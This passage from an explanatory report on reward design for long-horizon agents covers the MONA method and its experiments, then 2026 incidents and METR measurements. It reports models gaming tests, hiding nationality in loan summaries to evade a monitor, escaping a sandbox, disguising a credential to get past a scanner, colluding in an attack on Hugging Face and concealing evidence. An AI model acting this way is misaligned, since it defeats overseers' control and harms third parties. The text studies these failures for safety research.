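OpenAI Five used a gradual change of this kind to teach teamwork. A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how far the five characters shared their rewards:

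rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄,

where ρᵢ is what character i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. The team's total is the same for any τ, but with τ = 0 each character benefits only from its own rewards, and with τ = 1 all five receive the average. Early in training, τ = 0 worked best because each character got clearer feedback on its own actions. At intermediate skill levels 0.5 was better. OpenAI raised τ to 1 over training, and also lengthened the horizon so that a reward lost half its value after five minutes instead of 46 seconds.

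The order of these changes may have affected the final agent. When Berner and colleagues retrained the system with all the game's features present from the start, agents that used one item, the Divine Rapier, got steadily worse. A character who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up. In the original run, they had added the item only after τ reached 1. They suspect that introducing it earlier made rewards too erratic for the agent to learn accurate values. When they banned the item and trained again, the agent kept improving.

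## Optimising one step at a time with an overseer's approval

Rewarding every step doesn't by itself make a long trajectory predictable, because most training methods add up the rewards. An agent can learn to accept less reward now for more later, and the later reward may come from something its designers never considered. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose taking this kind of planning out of training. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), was developed at Google DeepMind and trains the agent to do well on the current step only. An overseer judges how useful that step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a team or a model that stands in for them.

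### Reward now plus approval

In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ E[ v(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. MONA replaces the second term, the expected later return, with the overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and treat each step as a complete episode. This changes the objective, so MONA is not a credit assignment method.

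Suppose the overseer of the half-trained robot forecasts a 60 per cent chance of success if the robot picks up the key and 20 per cent if it steps away. A robot trained with MONA learns to pick up the key every time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's, because the agent always takes the action that is best according to those values. The agent's policy is therefore optimal if the expert's policy is optimal.

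As discussed earlier, when the reward equals a state's value, an agent can stay in a good state and collect that reward at every step. Under MONA, an agent gains nothing by doing so, because training never adds up approval from different steps.

### Hacks that need more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to.

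Suppose a sensor at the door triggers the final reward in the key task. The robot could remove the sensor's cover in one step and press the contact underneath in the next, which would earn the reward of 1 without the key. An honest attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The overseer doesn't know about the contact and thinks removing the cover would just waste a step and lower the chance of success to 85 per cent.

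| First action | Reward now | Expected later reward | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the key | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Remove the cover | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

Ordinary training favours removing the cover, while MONA favours fetching the key. The overseer only had to see no benefit in removing the cover, and could do so without recognising it as the first step of a hack. But if the cover had already fallen off, pressing the contact would earn 1 immediately, more than the 0.9 for setting off towards the key. A robot trained with MONA would then press the contact unless the overseer recognised the hack and disapproved.

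Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises. In ordinary training, such chains run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, its reward and its approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a later hack, but it still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

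The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. If the overseer mistakenly assigned an approval of 0.95 to removing the cover, the robot would remove it and be one step away from the hack. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reach a multi-step hack by accident in this way, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

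### Supervising the process

MONA develops an older idea. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by the research organisation Ought, distinguishes process-based systems from outcome-based ones. Process-based systems break a task into parts that people understand and receive feedback on their reasoning steps, while outcome-based systems receive feedback on final results. Ought prefers process-based systems because they can help with tasks whose outcomes aren't available for training, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, and because in the long term they may prevent catastrophes caused by systems that game measures of outcomes.

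Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit his proposals as the source of their approval signal in a blog post also titled *MONA*. They distinguish two ways training can make an agent take account of the future. Designers can reward actions that they expect to be useful, or they can let training discover which actions lead to later reward. An agent trained the first way is easier to predict, because it has an incentive to use only strategies that make sense to the people who reward it.

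In the key task, designers could forecast much of the robot's route before training it by asking which moves the overseer would approve from each square. Some choices would remain open, since an overseer who cares only about speed approves equally of all 4,900 quickest solutions. An overseer who also cares about the vase can approve less of moving onto its square, which is easy to judge because the damage happens in a single step.

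Process reward models also score individual steps, but developers often use them with ordinary training. A language model can then learn to write an early step that makes a later score easier to earn. MONA prevents this by excluding later rewards when training the agent on each step.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards, so any difference came from whether later rewards influenced earlier steps.

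In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was mainly the share of Gemini's tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The models trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but their programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers withheld. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. They had told the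 model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so its starting behaviour was unusual.

The second experiment involved loan applications. The same model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at it. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

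Ordinary training exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, a Welsh teacher had an income only $355 above her expenses, and the summary presented her finances as sound. With "Welsh" changed to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Across the data, changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's reward but hardly affected the MONA model's, which stayed close to the limit of 0.4. These results come from five seeds.

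The penalty may not be why the model hid nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and with ordinary training the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it. If so, designers who knew only the reward would have struggled to predict how the model would use the information.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both.

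Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. This horizon works much like the n-step return in temporal-difference learning, with the overseer's approval in place of the critic's estimate. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent learned the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors it performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

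The researchers also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one, so it can help even after the agent has discovered the hack.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA can prevent hacks that agents learn under ordinary training. They are weaker evidence about realistic tasks, because the researchers designed the experiments to produce hacking and the language models took only two steps per episode. A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to make the agents collude, but the agents ended up bidding honestly under both ordinary training and MONA.

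### Approval that depends on results

Overseers might make better forecasts if they could see what an action led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The model being trained couldn't coordinate its own actions across steps, but it could still influence the frozen model. It learned to write positive or negative summaries depending on nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the summaries.

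Hacking returned because a hidden hint now raised approval whenever it led to the right decision, even if a person would have seen no value in it. Approval therefore has to depend on how useful an action seems to the overseer, not on what it achieves. Many of the dense rewards described earlier don't meet this condition, including step scores based on how often sampled continuations succeed.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

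1. The overseer approves of steps that would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator or the real environment, and approval depends on the result.
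5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which makes MONA the same as ordinary training.

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The third can fail without anyone intending it. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer why.

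### Training a model to approve

People can't easily rate every step of a long task. Eight attempts of 64 turns each would need 512 ratings for a single problem, so developers would probably train a model to provide most of them. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a first attempt at this in the gridworld.

Heath first checked the original result against the released data. The ordinary agent ended training with a hacking rate of 91.5 per cent and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent of episodes. The MONA agent, with ideal approval, never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of episodes. The check confirmed the published figures but did not independently repeat the neural-network training.

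Heath then trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour from a step and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

The run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect poor training rather than good oversight. With longer training, the agent could become more capable, or hacking could reappear. The classifiers also had to learn from examples of hacking, whereas MONA's main advantage is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacks.

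### Hacks within a single step

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. A chatbot can still flatter its users if that gets a single reply a high rating. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This hack worked within one step, and only the penalty for long code kept it from increasing the model's total reward.

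Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single step is usually easier to evaluate than a long plan and can do less damage. Designers can choose the size of a step, and should keep it small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm with it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this may be difficult for a very capable agent. A person can judge one line of code more easily than a whole program, but a strong agent might do serious harm with a single command.

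### Plans the overseer can't foresee

An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose the overseer of the key task doesn't know about the passage under the floor. Entering it looks like a wasted move to the overseer, so the robot keeps taking 17 steps when it could take 9. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

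The agent isn't limited to what the overseer would do, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. It could also earn approval for an unfamiliar step by explaining it. If a robot pointed out the passage, the overseer could revise the forecast. But an agent that can argue for its actions can also mislead the overseer, which makes single-step hacking more likely.

Small mistakes by the overseer needn't ruin a task. In the discussion below the blog post, one of the MONA researchers gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table, where the overseer mistakenly approves opening the menu. The overseer can then approve going back, so the agent wastes a few steps but still makes the booking. The researcher also recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many such errors.

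In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes discusses a version of this approach in which an AI thinks in isolation, proposes a step, and receives feedback on the proposal before anyone sees its consequences. He agrees that this could stop training from rewarding small, unnoticed attempts to gain power. But he thinks the alignment tax for highly capable systems could be "potentially infinite", because such an AI might be unable to do anything significant.

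Trial and error is most valuable where people can't predict which steps will work. If an agent sends an email to a potential client, ordinary training can base the reward on the reply, whereas a MONA overseer has to judge the email when the agent writes it. On a task with hundreds of such decisions, an agent trained with MONA might never learn what the overseer doesn't already know.

The MONA experiments are some evidence against the most pessimistic view, because the agent became a better programmer despite incomplete feedback. They don't settle the question for long tasks. The proof that MONA can find an optimal policy assumes perfect forecasts, which overseers won't have for work that nobody knows how to do. Byrnes has in mind systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, with a critic and an internal model of the world, and says his conclusions may not apply to language models.

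### Goals inside the model

An agent trained one step at a time may still think further ahead. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next token, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues credit Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) with raising the related risk that a model might pursue goals its training didn't directly encourage. The CoinRun agents showed that a trained agent's goal can differ from the one its reward was meant to teach.

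An agent with such a goal could reason about its situation and choose a step that commits it to a harmful plan later. MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but other parts of training might produce an agent that does. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this a reasonable concern, though they don't think it is inevitable.

Byrnes regards it as a large unsolved problem, especially if the AI does a lot of thinking between steps. An AI that spends five hours working out a proposal gets a better rating if it plans well, invents new strategies and anticipates how the auditors will react. Those abilities would also help it pursue an unwanted goal. Shorter thinking times might reduce the risk but would probably also make the proposals worse.

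The overseer's approvals therefore indicate what training encourages, but they only partly predict what the agent will do. Designers would still have to test whether the agent behaves the same way in situations where its goals could diverge from what the overseer approves.

### When the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking did serious harm, so the loss of capability from MONA wasn't justified. They recommended better monitoring first.

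They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. They also expected the balance to change as agents became more capable, until developers could no longer count on noticing a hack or correcting the agent afterwards. They thought MONA might then be necessary but would not be sufficient.

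## How predictable long trajectories are in current AI agents

In early 2025, MONA's developers thought companies could still catch most reward hacking in time. In 2026, OpenAI and outside evaluators described agents that worked for hours or days and did things their developers hadn't expected, including an attack on another company. These accounts describe what the agents did in detail but explain much less about why, because developers publish little about the rewards they use in training.

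### An hour spent getting past a block

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

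In one incident, an OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its own model to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit them to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, taking an hour to find a way through its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have blocked the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the model's new technique and used it.

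In a second incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it disguised the credential. It wrote to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

Earlier models had given up on the contest submission when they met the same block, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what this one would do. A more persistent model can succeed much more often even if it is no better at any single attempt. Suppose each attempt to get round a block has an independent 1 per cent chance of working. A model that stops after one attempt gets through 1 per cent of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts gets through 87 per cent of the time. A test that stopped the second model after ten attempts would measure a success rate of about 10 per cent.

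OpenAI also found that controls on single actions weren't enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. Multi-step reward hacking poses the same difficulty during training.

### What changed before OpenAI restored access

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes:

1. It built new tests from the incidents it had observed.
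2. It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models got worse at this during long runs.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session, after which the user decides whether the model may continue.
4. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion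 of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

The account gives no figures for how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. OpenAI also notes that replaying the situation may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect.

OpenAI concludes that developers can't anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they also need limited releases, close monitoring and the ability to intervene. This approach depends more on stopping a bad trajectory in time than on predicting it. It probably reduces capability less than MONA does, since the model can still find plans that nobody foresaw, but the monitor has to detect a bad plan while the model is carrying it out.

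### Cheating and the length of tasks

METR, which evaluates AI systems, had been reporting similar behaviour for a year. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding an existing solution. They often succeeded, although METR had designed the tasks to be hard to cheat on. The rates were low at first. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) quotes METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 attempted reward hacking in 1 to 2 per cent of its runs on two sets of tasks.

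By June 2026, cheating was common enough to upset the measurements themselves. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. (This is a measure of capability, unlike the horizon over which an agent's rewards count.) When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

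| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of the estimates as robust. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

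The problem affects more than one model. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) also found cheating among runs that appeared to succeed on very long tasks. A pass rate can therefore be a poor predictor of how often an agent will do the work as its users intended.

METR was still somewhat reassured by how overt the misbehaviour was. OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had also found and shared incidents from its own use. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

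### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

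Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Zvi Mowshowitz gave a different motive in *AI #178* (July 2026), where he described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers.

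That belief was wrong, so even a designer who knew exactly how the scorer worked would have had no reason to expect this attack. To predict it, the designer would also have needed to know what the agents believed about the scorer, and that they could share their beliefs with hundreds of others.

The agents' cooperation is hard to explain by reward alone. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the group useful information. An agent that expects to fail anyway neither gains nor loses reward by helping, so its own reward doesn't determine whether it helps. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain this.

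The investigation has important limits. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of this material, and they can't rule out that it made errors or misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained records the agents had falsified, apparently in small tests.

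### Whether sparse rewards are the cause

Persistence, disregard for limits and interest in the scorer are what one might expect from training that rewards only the final result. The connection is clearer in tasks that no honest method can solve, because they can reward only cheating. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at such a task. If one attempt cheats and passes, GRPO reinforces it, and if none does, the model learns nothing from the group.

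A denser reward wouldn't necessarily help. If each honest attempt also earned 0.2 for careful steps while the cheat still earned 1, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. To remove the incentive, the designers would have to reject the cheat, drop the task, or make the reward for honest work larger than the reward for passing. The first two correct a faulty reward without making it denser.

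Other causes could produce the same behaviour. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for pre-2024 models, so greater capability may be part of the explanation. It also suggests that reinforcement learning may teach persistence and creativity in general, and leaves open whether models would learn to hack even if every reward in training were correct. Some of the failures on long runs may have happened because models forgot their instructions, since OpenAI found that training its model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. In the contest incident, the model also had two conflicting sets of instructions.

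The software that runs a model's tools and manages its memory may also affect how an agent behaves. Chen and colleagues consider it unresolved how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from this software and how much from the model. A model that stops at an obstacle in one system might keep going in another that automatically prompts it to continue.

Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of presenting the incidents as mainly a problem of infrastructure and safeguards, when he thinks the cause is training that rewards misbehaviour. OpenAI did change the model's training as well as its monitoring before restoring access, but it made the changes together, so readers can't tell from its account how much each one helped.

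### An experiment with bad training tasks

The closest thing to a controlled comparison for frontier models comes from Anthropic. The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. In a simulation of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack, the model chose to hack.

On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to escape onto the internet or help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

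The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause reward hacking. It changed the quality of the tasks and not how often the model received reward, so it isn't evidence about sparse rewards. The results also suggest that designers can't forecast such a model's behaviour from the task alone, since the same request can get a different response if the model predicts that it is being graded.

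Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a similar focus on grading by another method. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, the researchers told models what the grader, the user, the developer or the law preferred, and then reversed those preferences. The models followed the grader's preferences more than the others'. This helps distinguish trying to score well from trying to please the user, but either a sparse or a dense reward could have produced the focus on grading.

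### Comparisons that would separate the causes

To test reward density directly, researchers could train three groups of copies of one model on the same long tasks, with the same final checks. The first group would get only the final reward. The second would get the same total reward per episode, but spread over earlier steps. The third would get the final reward plus extra rewards for good steps.

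A difference between the first two groups would point to credit assignment, since they have the same objective. If only the third group behaved differently, the change in objective would be the likely cause. Each group would need many runs, because repeated runs of the same procedure can differ widely, as they did in the arithmetic experiment by Feng and colleagues.

Other comparisons would test the rival explanations:

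| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty checks or impossible tasks | The share of such tasks in training | Little cheating when every task is sound |
| Reinforcement learning in general | The amount of training, with correct rewards | Cheating rises even though training never rewarded it |
| Forgotten instructions | Reminders of the rules during a long run | Fewer violations after a reminder |
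| Prompts or surrounding software | The set-up, with the same model | Large differences between set-ups |

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposed a simple version of the second comparison, testing reasoning models against the models they were trained from. As described earlier, R1-Zero had a higher exploit rate than DeepSeek-V3, which is evidence of this kind, but the two models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

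Developers' training records already contain some of the evidence about what causes misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it appeared suddenly. If cheating rose soon after a developer added a batch of faulty tasks, that would be evidence against reward density as the main cause. Sparse reward would be a more likely cause if cheating rose as episodes got longer, with the tasks otherwise unchanged.

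### What longer training episodes will produce

Researchers also disagree about what will happen as developers train agents on longer episodes. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he expects models to learn short-term reward hacking. He argued that developers will run reinforcement learning on trajectories of perhaps a week or a month at most, rather than a year, so a model should learn to take whatever opportunities raise its score within that time. An ambition such as taking over the world needs a much longer horizon. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, but doesn't think that should be the default prediction.

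Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, is more worried. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have strong commercial reasons to train agents for work such as running a company. Such training rewards an agent for gathering resources and influence. The agent also has to pursue consistent goals to do this work well over a long period, so enough training is likely to produce agents with long-term goals of their own. Most such agents would want to appear aligned to protect those goals, and training that rewards only outcomes would then put no pressure on the goals to change.

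At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 per cent, the highest of the three threats he considered. By November 2025 he still thought it the most concerning, but said developers had hardly encountered it yet because they had done little training of this kind.

A small example shows where the two arguments differ. Agents run a shop in seven-day training episodes, and their reward is the cash in the till at the end. One agent cares only about that reward, so it sells all its stock and finishes with £1,000. Another wants the shop to grow for years, so it keeps some stock and finishes with £800. Training favours the first agent, as Shah would expect. A third agent also wants the shop to grow for years, but it realises that training will change it if it scores badly. It therefore sells everything and also finishes with £1,000, which means the reward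 can't distinguish it from the first.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this point more generally. Models that seek high scores for their own sake behave almost the same in training as models that seek them to serve a later goal, so which kind emerges depends on other factors, such as which motives are simpler for a network to learn. Shah's argument is strongest against the second agent, and Hubinger's concern is mostly about the third. Longer episodes would also make the second agent more competitive, because restocking the shop increases reward when the episode lasts a year.

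The incidents of 2026 don't settle this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a project for days, but they were apparently trying to get passing scores on their benchmark tasks, which fits Shah's prediction. Yet they also sought access to other computers and recruited other agents, so an agent doesn't need a long-range goal to start gathering resources. Outsiders also can't tell how long the training episodes were. OpenAI says its long-running models may work for days or weeks, but a model can run for longer in use than it did in training.

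Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, from lectures in November 2026, that score-seeking is dangerous enough on its own. He thinks current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He also thinks the Hugging Face attack developed much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and weren't trying to take over completely. If he is right, keeping training episodes short would not be enough to make agents safe.

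Researchers could test the disagreement by training copies of a model on episodes of different lengths and then giving them choices that pay off only after the episode ends. In the shop, they might offer the agent cheap stock that arrives on day eight. If agents trained on longer episodes ordered it more often, even though doing so never raised their reward, that would support Hubinger. An agent hiding its goals might still decline, so the researchers would also have to vary whether the agent believed its choice could affect its training. Hubinger thinks researchers can probably begin to study the problem now by deliberately building models that have it.
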